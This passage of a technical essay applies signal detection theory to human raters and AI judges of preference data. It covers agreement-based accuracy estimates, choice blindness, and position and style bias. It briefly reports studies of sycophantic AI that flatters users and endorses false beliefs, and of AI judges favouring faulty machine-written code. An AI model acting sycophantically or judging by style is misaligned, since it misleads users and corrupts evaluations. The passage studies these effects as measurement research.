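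These values are low by the standards of a vision laboratory, where experimenters often adjust the stimulus to reach a d′ of 1 or more. We shouldn't use d′ to rank the groups of raters, because the pairs differ in difficulty as well as in subject.

Known answers can also reveal raters who choose the wrong item more often than the right one. Findeis and colleagues had several language models judge pairs of programs, each with a correct one written by a human and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools to run the code, the models chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, a d′ of −0.91 to −0.29. A preference for the style of machine-written code may explain this. Such judges could often agree with each other, and without the answer key their agreement would look like competence.

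For human raters, the most worrying version of this would be a preference for sycophantic answers, which flatter users or endorse their false beliefs. Nobody seems to have published human accuracy on pairs of one truthful and one sycophantic answer. The closest studies measure preference with no standard for a correct choice, so choosing a sycophantic system isn't a mistake if the person wants company. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

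An agreeable answer isn't always worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. To measure discrimination, a researcher would need pairs in which an answer key shows that the user is wrong.

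### From agreement to accuracy

Most papers on preference data report only agreement. With two strong assumptions, we can still get an accuracy out of it. Suppose two raters are each right with probability p on every pair, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)², and therefore

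p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The most quoted agreement rate, about 73%, comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. At 73%, p is 0.84 and d′ is 1.40. A second group, who took no screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. Either the screening didn't select for discrimination or agreement is a poor measure of it.

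Anthropic's figure of 63% is often quoted alongside OpenAI's, but it measures something else. The formula turns 63% into a p of 0.76 and a d′ of 0.98. However, the rate describes how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, and there is no reason to assume that the two groups were equally accurate. For raters with different accuracies, the formula becomes

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

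If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right on 63% of pairs, with a d′ of 0.47. If the researchers were right on 84% of pairs, the crowdworkers were right on 69%, with a d′ of 0.71. The crowdworkers' d′ reaches 0.98 only if they were as accurate as the researchers. Anthropic told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to fact-check much, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

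The table applies the equal-accuracy formula to rates among raters of the same kind. All the figures from before 2025 concern obsolete models and are mainly of historical interest.

| Source | Who agreed | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Researchers | 73% | 84% | 1.40 |
| Same | Labelers | 72% | 83% | 1.36 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training labelers | 72.6% | 84% | 1.38 |
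| Same | Unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 87% | 1.59 |
| *Safe RLHF* (2023) | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% | 74% | 0.92 |
| Same | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 81% | 1.23 |
| Same | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% | 79% | 1.13 |
| *BigCodeArena* (2025) | Two programming experts | 83.2% | 91% | 1.87 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | People judging persuasiveness | 56.0% | 67% | 0.63 |
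| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers | 55.3% | 66% | 0.59 |

In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Two people can see the same strengths and weaknesses in a response and still weigh them differently, and the formula counts that difference as error.

The lawyers agreed on 55.3% of comparisons, which implies an accuracy of 66.3%, close to the measured 66.9%. But the conditions were about as favorable to this estimate as one could design. Two lawyers who compared an excellent draft with a good one usually read different drafts, so the same sentence usually couldn't mislead both. Any preference they shared for longer drafts also pushed them toward the drafts that counted as better under the standard.

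The summarization data allow a second check. If each labeler is right 83% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three labelers should be right 92% of the time, and agreement with the researchers should rise from 72% for a single labeler to 78% for the majority. It rose to 77%, which supports the assumption that labelers err independently of one another, but this test would not detect mistakes that labelers and researchers both made.

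With three raters or groups, the general formula can give a separate accuracy for each. For *BigCodeArena*, the coding site that Lee also analyzed, two experts with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 sessions and voted again without seeing the original votes. The first expert agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time, the second agreed with them 86.0% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. These rates give accuracies of 87% for the first expert (d′ = 1.62), 94% for the second (d′ = 2.24) and 91% for the original voters (d′ = 1.86). By these estimates, the original voters were more accurate than the first expert. If we had used that expert as the standard, the voters would have scored 80.4%, with a d′ of 1.21.

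Crowdsourcing platforms usually test workers on gold-standard questions, for which they already have answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate reliability from the comparisons alone. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β for each worker, which is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who reverses every preference. They also describe an earlier version with the normal curve:

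P(w beats l) = Φ(β(r_w − r_l) / √2)

This is the forced-choice formula again, with d′ equal to β times the reward gap. The comparisons fit just as well if we reverse the sign of every reward and every β, so we have to assume that most workers choose the better response more often than not. The simpler agreement formula needs the same assumption, because raters who are right 24% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 76% of the time.

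### Why the estimate is usually too high

Even with the right sign, agreement tends to overstate accuracy, partly because raters share biases. Suppose a confident tone leads every rater to the wrong response in 20% of pairs, and on the rest each rater is right 80% of the time, independently. Accuracy is 64%, but the raters always agree on the first 20% of pairs, so total agreement is 74.4%. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 85% and a d′ of 1.46, when the d′ for 64% is 0.51. The bias would be hard to detect from the agreement rate, since 74.4% is close to what OpenAI's labelers achieved. The coding experts and voters could have the same problem, because they ran the same programs and may have liked the same polished interfaces.

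Mixed difficulty also raises the estimate, even when errors on each pair are independent. If half the pairs in a batch are so easy that every rater gets them right, and raters guess at random on the other half, accuracy is 75%. Agreement is also 75%, because raters always agree on the easy pairs and agree on half of the others. From that agreement, the formula estimates accuracy at 85%. In general, 2A − 1 is the average of (2p − 1)² over the pairs, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The two are equal only if all pairs are equally hard.

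In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest kind of comparison to about 80% on the easiest. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mix of difficulties would make the formula overstate accuracy by only half a percentage point. But difficulty must also vary a good deal within each kind, and the agreement rates don't show by how much. The effect on d′ is more complicated and belongs with the other failures of the conversion. The same paper reports agreement of about 95% when the researchers had discussed the comparisons, but the formula doesn't apply to that figure because their errors were no longer independent.

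Ties can bias estimates of rater accuracy in either direction. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs and excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed with each other. The remaining five reached only moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with a mean Cohen's κ of 0.68 on a similar scale. Counting a tie against a choice as a disagreement makes raters look less accurate than they are, while dropping every pair with a tie leaves mostly easy pairs and makes them look more accurate. Excluding the sixth person also raises agreement, whether or not that person was wrong.

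### Repeated choices and choice blindness

The agreement formula also works when one rater judges the same pairs twice, with the rater's own settled taste as the standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This implies that a single choice matches the person's settled taste 80% of the time, for a d′ of 1.19. With so few comparisons, d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.6. Choices marked as slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers excluded them when testing models. These people chose differently the second time on nearly a third of the pairs, so some disagreement between raters must come from individual raters being inconsistent.

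Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice when an experimenter secretly swaps what they chose for what they rejected and asks them to explain the choice. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic released with its 2022 paper. On four of the 20 trials, the page asking workers to justify their choice showed only the rejected response, under a heading that described it as the one they had chosen.

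The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and either missed or didn't mention the other 182 (91.0%, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%). One worker had chosen a response that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The workers failed to compare the text on the next page with their memory of the response they had picked and report the mismatch. The experiment doesn't measure whether they could tell the responses apart, because they had chosen before the swap and may have chosen well. A rater with a high d′ could easily fail to report the swap if they trusted the page and wanted to get on with the task.

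Signal detection theory suggests another reason for caution, because objecting to a swap is a yes/no task and 9% is only the hit rate. Wu coded objections only on swapped trials, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with. If workers objected on one unswapped trial in 200, their d′ for noticing swaps would be about 1.2, which is respectable, and they would have set a very high threshold for accusing the website of an error. There is some evidence that they had, since eleven workers objected at least once and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. Of all 200 justifications, 34.5% referred to content from the response the worker had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Only 21.0% clearly drew on the swapped text, and most of the rest were too vague to assign to either.

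The experiment gives good reason to distrust written justifications. Some developers ask raters to explain their choices as a check on quality, but these workers' explanations for choices they hadn't made were as long as those for choices they had. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rater had a reason when choosing. The results are also consistent with many of the pairs being close in quality, since a swap between two equally mediocre answers is easy to miss, but the experiment didn't vary the gap in quality.

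In the same study, the workers agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is better evidence of how well they discriminate than the previous figure. Their d′ is 0.22 if we treat the existing labels as correct, and 0.64 if we assume the workers and the original labelers were equally accurate. Both values are low, and the second is too high if the two groups shared biases or the pairs varied in difficulty.

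Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the damage. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved after reversing 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu estimates from Anthropic's 63% agreement that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong before these reversals, but that seems too low. Two raters with error rates of 10–15% would agree on roughly 75–82% of pairs, and by the equal-accuracy formula, 63% agreement implies that about a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

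## How is position bias separated from discrimination?

The d′ values so far come from percentages pooled over both positions, so any position bias makes them too low. To measure the bias and remove its effect, we have to score the pairs separately by the position of the better response.

### Splitting the pairs by position

H is the rate at which a rater chooses the first response when it is better, and F is the rate at which they wrongly choose it when the second is better. A rater who is right on 85% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 65% when it comes second has an H of 0.85 and an F of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

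The first impression minus the second averages d′ when the first response is better and −d′ when the second is better, with the same standard deviation of √2 as before. A biased rater picks the first response when this difference exceeds some cutoff other than zero. If the cutoff lies c standard deviations of the difference from zero, then

z(H) = d′/√2 − c

z(F) = −d′/√2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′:

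d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here the position criterion, c, is negative when the rater needs less evidence to pick the first response than the second, and positive when the rater needs more. It applies only to the comparison and doesn't describe how good a response must be for the rater to accept it.

For the rater above, z(H) is 1.04 and z(F) is −0.39, so d′ is 1.01 and c is −0.33. The table compares this rater with an unbiased rater and one with a much stronger position bias. The last column gives the accuracy each would reach with the same d′ and no position bias.

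| Correct, better response first | Correct, better response second | Pooled | d′ from pooled accuracy | d′ from the split | c | Accuracy without the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 75% |
| 85% | 65% | 75% | 0.95 | 1.01 | −0.33 | 76% |
| 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 78% |

A 20-point gap between the positions lowers accuracy by only about one point, but a 50-point gap lowers it by nearly eight. Ranking the raters by pooled accuracy alone would put the third rater last, although this rater discriminates best.

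With 200 pairs in each position, the standard error for the second rater is 0.10 for d′ and 0.07 for c. We can therefore be confident that the rater leans toward the first response, but correcting d′ from 0.95 to 1.01 changes it by less than its standard error. For the third rater, the correction is 0.33 and the standard error is 0.12, so separating bias from discrimination is well worthwhile.

The method can't measure discrimination if the rater always picks the first response. H and F are then both 1, and z is infinite for both, so d′ is undefined. Pooled accuracy is 50%, which would give a d′ of zero, as if the rater couldn't tell the responses apart. But the rater may be able to tell them apart very well or not at all, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which.

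### What randomizing the order fixes

Shuffling the order of the responses spreads position bias evenly over the models but doesn't recover the accuracy lost to it. Without the bias, the third rater in the table would be right on 78% of pairs, whether the better response came first or second. The bias raises that by 17 points when the better response comes first and lowers it by 33 when it comes second. The gain is smaller than the loss because the rater would already get most pairs right without the bias.

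Not shuffling the order of the responses is worse. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that CALM, a benchmark of biases in AI judges, always puts the better response first. The third rater would score 95% on pairs in that order. Lukassen and colleagues moved the better response to second place in half of the items before using the benchmark.

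Even when each pair is shown in both orders, position bias pulls win rates toward 50%, which can distort comparisons between models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs with usable position records, models chose the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, and in the median run position decided 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models chose them, but position decided 72% of its choices and only 26% of theirs. Among items on which a model picked the same text in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other models did.

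Opposite position biases can also cancel when raters are pooled. Suppose half of a team leans toward the first response as strongly as the third rater, and the other half leans equally strongly toward the second. Their pooled labels are right on 70% of pairs whether the better response comes first or second, which gives a c of zero and a d′ of 0.74, although every member has a d′ of 1.07. The analyst therefore has to compute c and d′ for each rater before averaging.

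### A shifted cutoff or a biased guess?

A gap between positions can come from how undecided observers guess, even without a shifted cutoff. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue that observers are sometimes undecided. Their model replaces the single cutoff with two boundaries on the difference between the impressions. The observer picks one stimulus above the upper boundary, picks the other below the lower boundary, and is undecided in between. If there are only two buttons, an undecided observer has to guess and may favor one of them.

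Allowing for undecided responses can change d′ a good deal. Suppose a rater clearly sees the better response in 55% of pairs, clearly prefers the worse one in 5%, and is undecided on the other 40%, where the rater presses "first" three times out of four. The rater is then right on 55 + 30 = 85% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 55 + 10 = 65% when it comes second, the same as the second rater in the table. But if the boundaries of the undecided range lie equally far on either side of zero, this rater's d′ is 1.25, not 1.01.

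No amount of two-button data from pairs like these could distinguish the two raters. The split gives only two numbers, H and F, while the indecision model has four unknowns: d′, the two boundaries and the lean in guessing. In this example, any d′ above 1.01 fits the data for some combination of the other three. The standard formula gives the lowest value because guessing discards evidence that a cutoff would use. The formula underestimates d′ even for a rater who guesses evenly and so shows no position bias. Varying the difficulty doesn't help much either. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalyzed published experiments and found strong and widespread differences between intervals. It reports that the two models fit such data indistinguishably but give meaningfully different estimates of sensitivity.

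The simplest remedy is to add a third button for "undecided". Raters then don't have to guess when they are undecided, so the model no longer needs a parameter for guessing bias and has only three unknowns. Each position supplies two independent response proportions instead of one, for a total of four. That is one more than the number of unknowns, so the model can be checked against the data. In García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's simulations, three buttons gave more accurate estimates than two from the same number of trials. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, used three response options, but the practice fell out of favor when signal detection theory arrived.

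Many labeling screens have a tie button already, so the indecision model also suggests a better way of handling ties. If the boundaries are symmetric,

d′ = [z(share right) − z(share wrong)] / √2

where both shares are out of all pairs, ties included. For the planted-error study by Findeis and colleagues, this gives a d′ of 0.85 (computed here), compared with 1.04 when ties are left out and 0.82 when they are split evenly. For the assistant comparisons with 39 ties out of 96, it gives 0.55, between the earlier 0.47 and 0.82. In both cases, splitting the ties comes much closer than dropping them. This assumes that people pressed the button when they couldn't decide, and not because they firmly believed the responses were equally good.

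Pairs of identical responses offer another test. Neither response is better, so any preference for a side is position bias, and no reference standard is needed. With only two buttons, the share of "first" choices may not separate the two explanations. If the rater forms a fresh noisy impression of each copy, the shifted cutoff predicts 63% and the indecision model 64%. If the rater notices that the texts are the same, the difference in evidence is exactly zero, and the shifted cutoff predicts 100% and the indecision model 75%. An "undecided" button separates the explanations much better, because the indecision model predicts that the rater will press it on 55% of identical pairs even with fresh noise, while a rater with a single cutoff should never need it. But raters who spot the duplicates may suspect a trick, so their behavior on these pairs may not carry over to ordinary ones.

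The experimental evidence is divided. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) describes a detection experiment that recorded guesses separately. The interval bias disappeared when those guesses were excluded. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, found that a shifted cutoff fitted nearly all the data showing a preference for one response key better than the indecision model did. These experiments used simple visual stimuli, and a rater undecided between two long answers may behave differently.

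Linares and colleagues also separated a preference for a key from a bias in perception. Their participants judged whether a pattern of stripes pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark, which was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Moving the mark reversed which key went with which tilt, so a perceptual bias should favor a different key for each position of the mark, while a habit of pressing one key should favor the same key for both. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 favored a key. A labeling team could do something similar by sometimes asking which response is worse. If the first response seems better to people because they read it with fresh attention, they will call the second one worse, but if they just like the left-hand button, they will call the first one worse.

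When a task has more than two responses, splitting by position gets cumbersome and fitting a model is easier. *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (DeCarlo, 2014) presents a model that allows for bias with any number of options and can be estimated by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods.

### How strongly do people lean?

*Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) notes that position effects are common in perception experiments, whether the stimuli appear one after the other or side by side. There is much less evidence on position effects in preference labels, and most of it doesn't separate the effect of position from that of quality.

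Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected judgments from three to five annotators on each pair, with no option to call the responses equally good. The combined label favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the remaining pairs averaged out to no preference. The annotators may have favored the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Before choosing, the same annotators had rated each response for helpfulness, and the second response also got the higher rating more often (39.3% versus 33.9%). This is weak evidence that the second responses were better, because the annotators could see both responses when they rated them.

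Even if position explains the whole difference, the bias has little effect on accuracy. If the better response was equally likely to be in either position and the labels behave like the choices of one rater with a d′ of 1, the bias corresponds to a c of about 0.11 and lowers accuracy by roughly a tenth of a percentage point (computed here).

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, shows a larger imbalance. Annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so we can't tell how often response A was better. If position bias caused the entire imbalance, it would lower the accuracy of a rater with a d′ of 1 by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

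Showing the same pair in both orders separates position bias from discrimination. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a large study of ten Indian languages, did this with 10% of its pairs. On average, human annotators and GPT-4 as a judge each kept the same verdict after the swap more than 90% of the time.

That is surprisingly high, since noise alone should change many verdicts. An unbiased rater with a d′ of 1 who judges a pair twice, with fresh noise each time, gives the same answer only 64% of the time. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 68.0% of the time. In *PARIKSHA*, each human verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, which reduces noise. The models also ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that sometimes wrote gibberish, so many of the pairs must have been easy. The result shows that position had little influence on those verdicts,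 but a single annotator might be less consistent on close pairs.

### Why studies of AI judges disagree

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, and researchers can easily have them judge the same pair twice. Results from 2026 range from almost no position bias to picking the same side in half of all comparisons.

Lukassen and colleagues found the least bias. They gave seven language models 439 pairs in both orders, and also sent the original prompt twice to measure how often the verdict changed by chance. After they subtracted these chance changes, swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 for each of the five 2026 models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. None met the researchers' standard for a bias, a confidence interval entirely above 5 per 100. For two 2024 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the figures were 37 and 21 per 100, respectively.

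All eight typed decision models in the same study had a position bias. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Several are language models trained further for this purpose. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, started from Qwen3.8-27B, which showed no position bias as an ordinary judge. The bias may come from the extra training, the lack of a written explanation before the verdict, or the way the models receive the question. The study can't separate these causes.

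Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, most of them older models, and found that they favored the first position on average. The judges chose whichever response came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second on 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. The judges varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first position both times on 45.7% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did so on 2.2%, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second position. Qwen3-32B favored neither position much but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts, mostly because it switched to or from a tie, so a low rate of consistent verdicts doesn't prove position bias. An unbiased but noisy judge should choose the first position both times about as often as it chooses the second both times, so position bias can be measured by the difference between those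 two rates.

The direction of position bias can depend on the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models to compare length-matched summaries of news articles. When the judges had to choose one summary, between 24% and 53% of verdicts reversed after the order was swapped. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%. A position criterion measured with one prompt may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

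These studies disagree partly because their pairs differ in difficulty. The same cutoff has a much larger effect when the responses are close in quality. With a c of −0.33 and fresh noise on each judgment, a swap reverses 49% of verdicts at a d′ of 0.5 but only 4% at a d′ of 3. *AudioJudge* (2025) found this pattern in models that compare speech recordings. Their position bias grew as the gap in rated quality narrowed. Zarei and colleagues used near-paraphrases of equal length, so we should expect many reversals. Within that set, however, the pairs whose verdicts reversed scored hardly higher on automatic measures of similarity than the others. Comparing c instead of reversal rates would remove the effect of difficulty, but none of these studies reports c.

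Letting the judge reason also seems to reduce position bias. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as workplace trade-offs, and swapped the labels on the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with each labeling. Averaged over the two labelings, it chose each option exactly half the time and so looked neutral. When the researchers reached the model through a subscription client, it favored the same letter under both labelings on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% when they used the developer's programming interface directly, and to 22% when they also turned reasoning on. A model with no preference would appear to favor the same letter on about 34% of the dilemmas by chance, so the 22% is no sign of bias. Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so something else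 about the client must explain the drop from 61% to 39%.

Won and colleagues studied value dilemmas in which neither answer is better, so there is no d′ to measure. Their result doesn't contradict the low bias that Lukassen and colleagues found in newer models. The dilemmas resemble pairs of equally good responses, where even a small lean toward one position can decide the choice, whereas Lukassen and colleagues' judges usually compared responses that differed in quality. Those judges also wrote a short explanation before choosing, while the models with the strongest lean in Won and colleagues' study answered with a single letter.

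Zarei and colleagues' experiment also bears on whether AI judges shift their cutoff or guess when undecided. Adding an "Equal" option reduced full reversals in seven of eight settings, as the indecision model would predict. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's full reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, it chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other, so its verdicts were less consistent overall. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, and its full reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Its behavior looks more like a shifted cutoff than a biased guess, although rarely choosing "Equal" is weak evidence that the model was never undecided.

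### Keeping only the verdicts that survive a swap

A common remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. The table shows the effect on the third rater introduced at the start, who is right on 95% of pairs in one order and 45% in the other, and on an unbiased rater with the same d′ of 1.07. The figures assume independent noise on each judgment.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Strong lean toward first | No lean |
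|---|---|---|
| Better response both times | 43% | 60% |
| Worse response both times | 3% | 5% |
| First position both times | 52% | 17% |
| Second position both times | 2% | 17% |

The biased rater's verdicts are 94% correct on the pairs that survive the filter, up from 70% for single judgments, but the rater has to judge every pair twice and more than half of the pairs are discarded. If we kept the discarded pairs and settled them by a coin flip, accuracy over the whole batch would be 70% again. The filter selects the pairs on which the rater is more likely to be right and doesn't improve the judgment of the others. Even the unbiased rater loses about a third of the pairs because of noise alone.

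Discarding pairs where the judge's choice changes when the responses are swapped may be reasonable for building a training set if pairs are plentiful and wrong labels do a lot of harm. But the remaining pairs are mostly easy ones, and a reward model probably learns more from close calls. A judge that always prefers the longer response will also pass this filter every time.

The filter inflates the estimate of discrimination. Converting 94% to d′ gives about 2.2, twice the rater's true value. The filter also changes win rates. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, removing the items decided by position moved a model's share of choices by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.4. Instead of filtering, Żatuchin recommends recording the position on every trial and including it in the statistical model, which keeps all the data.

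A judge may be consistent but rarely pick a winner. Zarei and colleagues had judges rate the summaries on four criteria. Adding both an "Equal" option and a written analysis before the verdict cut total inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons, and consistently named a winner on only 9% to 29%. The paper reports the share of pairs with a winner alongside the consistency rate, which at least lets readers see this.

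If a judge can report how confident it is, averaging its confidence over the two orders is better than discarding pairs. Averaging keeps every pair, and a bias toward one position helps a response in one order and hurts it in the other. If the third rater's noise were independent between the two judgments, averaging could bring its accuracy to 86% on all pairs. An AI judge is likely to gain less because it tends to repeat its misreadings. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from typed decision models over both orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and each pair had to be judged twice.

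## How is style bias separated from discrimination?

Showing a pair in both orders cancels position bias but not style bias, because a long answer is still long after the swap. In the forced-choice model, position bias moves the cutoff, while a favored style adds to the evidence for a response, so bullet points can make up for a wrong date. To separate style from quality, we need some pairs in which the better response has the favored style and others in which the worse response has it.

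### Crossing style with quality

Suppose a favored style adds an amount s to the rater's impression of any response that has it. We can call s the style pull and measure it in the same units as d′, which we shorten to d here. The impression of the better response minus that of the worse one averages d + s when the better response has the style and d − s when the worse one has it. The standard deviation is √2 as before, so

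z(correct, style on the better response) = (d + s) / √2

z(correct, style on the worse response) = (d − s) / √2

Adding the two lines and dividing by √2 gives d. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives s.

In a crossed design, the better response has the style in half of the pairs and the worse response has it in the other half. Suppose a rater who likes bullet points is right on 88% of pairs when the better response has them and 60% when the worse one does. The z values are 1.175 and 0.253, so d is 1.01 and s is 0.65. Bullet points sway this rater about two-thirds as much as the difference in quality does. With 200 pairs in each half, the standard error of both estimates is about 0.10. A negative s would mean that the rater dislikes the style, and an s larger than d would put accuracy below 50% on pairs where the worse response has the style.

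If neither response had bullet points, the rater would be right on 76% of pairs. In an ordinary batch, raw accuracy depends on how often style and quality coincide:

| Pairs with the style on the better response | Raw accuracy | d′ from raw accuracy | Actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 82% | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 88% | 1.66 | 1.01 |

At 80%, accuracy overstates the rater's discrimination by almost a third. Even in a balanced batch, the estimate is slightly low, for the same reason that pooling over positions lowers it. Position must also be balanced within each half, or position bias will distort the estimate of s.

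The equations assume that the gap in quality is the same in both groups, which may not hold if the groups come from sorting an existing dataset by whether the better response is also the longer one. Suppose the gap is 1.66 when the better response is longer and only 0.36 when it is shorter. A rater who doesn't care about length would then score 88% and 60%, the same as the rater who likes bullet points.

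Writing every response in both styles avoids this problem. One good answer and one bad answer give four versions, so the same content appears in both halves of the design. We can also pair the two plain versions, and the two bulleted ones. If bullet points only add a fixed amount to a response's perceived quality, accuracy should be 76% on both kinds of matched pair. If accuracy is lower when both answers have bullet points, the formatting also makes the difference in quality harder to see, so it reduces discrimination as well as biasing raters toward bulleted responses.

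### Adjusting for style by regression

Few preference datasets contain matched versions, so analysts usually estimate the effect of style by regression. With a reference standard, the forced-choice version is

P(first chosen) = Φ[(d·x + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …) / √2 − c]

Here x is 1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is, each f is the difference between the responses in one feature, such as length, and c is the position criterion. With a single feature that only one response has, the regression reduces to the crossed design. The regression needs some pairs in which the worse response has the favored style. If the better response is always the longer one, the data determine only the sum d + s. The lawyers' drafts come close to this, since the better one was almost always longer.

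The best-known regression of this kind is the style control on Chatbot Arena, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. Arena's voters supply no reference standard, so the formula has no x. Instead, each model has a strength, as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, and the log-odds of a win also depend on differences in style:

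log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁f₁ + γ₂f₂ + …

The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by their total, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a difference of 0.02, while 20 against 40 counts as 0.33. They found that length mattered most. After they adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

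*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025 and that Arena's published coefficient for length is 0.249. At that value, each additional standard deviation of relative length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.28, which would raise a 50% win rate to 56% (computed here). The coefficient varies with the voters and the answers. *RSI Arena* estimated it at 0.17 and 0.39 in the two stages of its own voting, and the interval for the first stage included zero.

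In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's method to adjust for emoji and emotional tone. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, also adjusts for whether a response contains citations.

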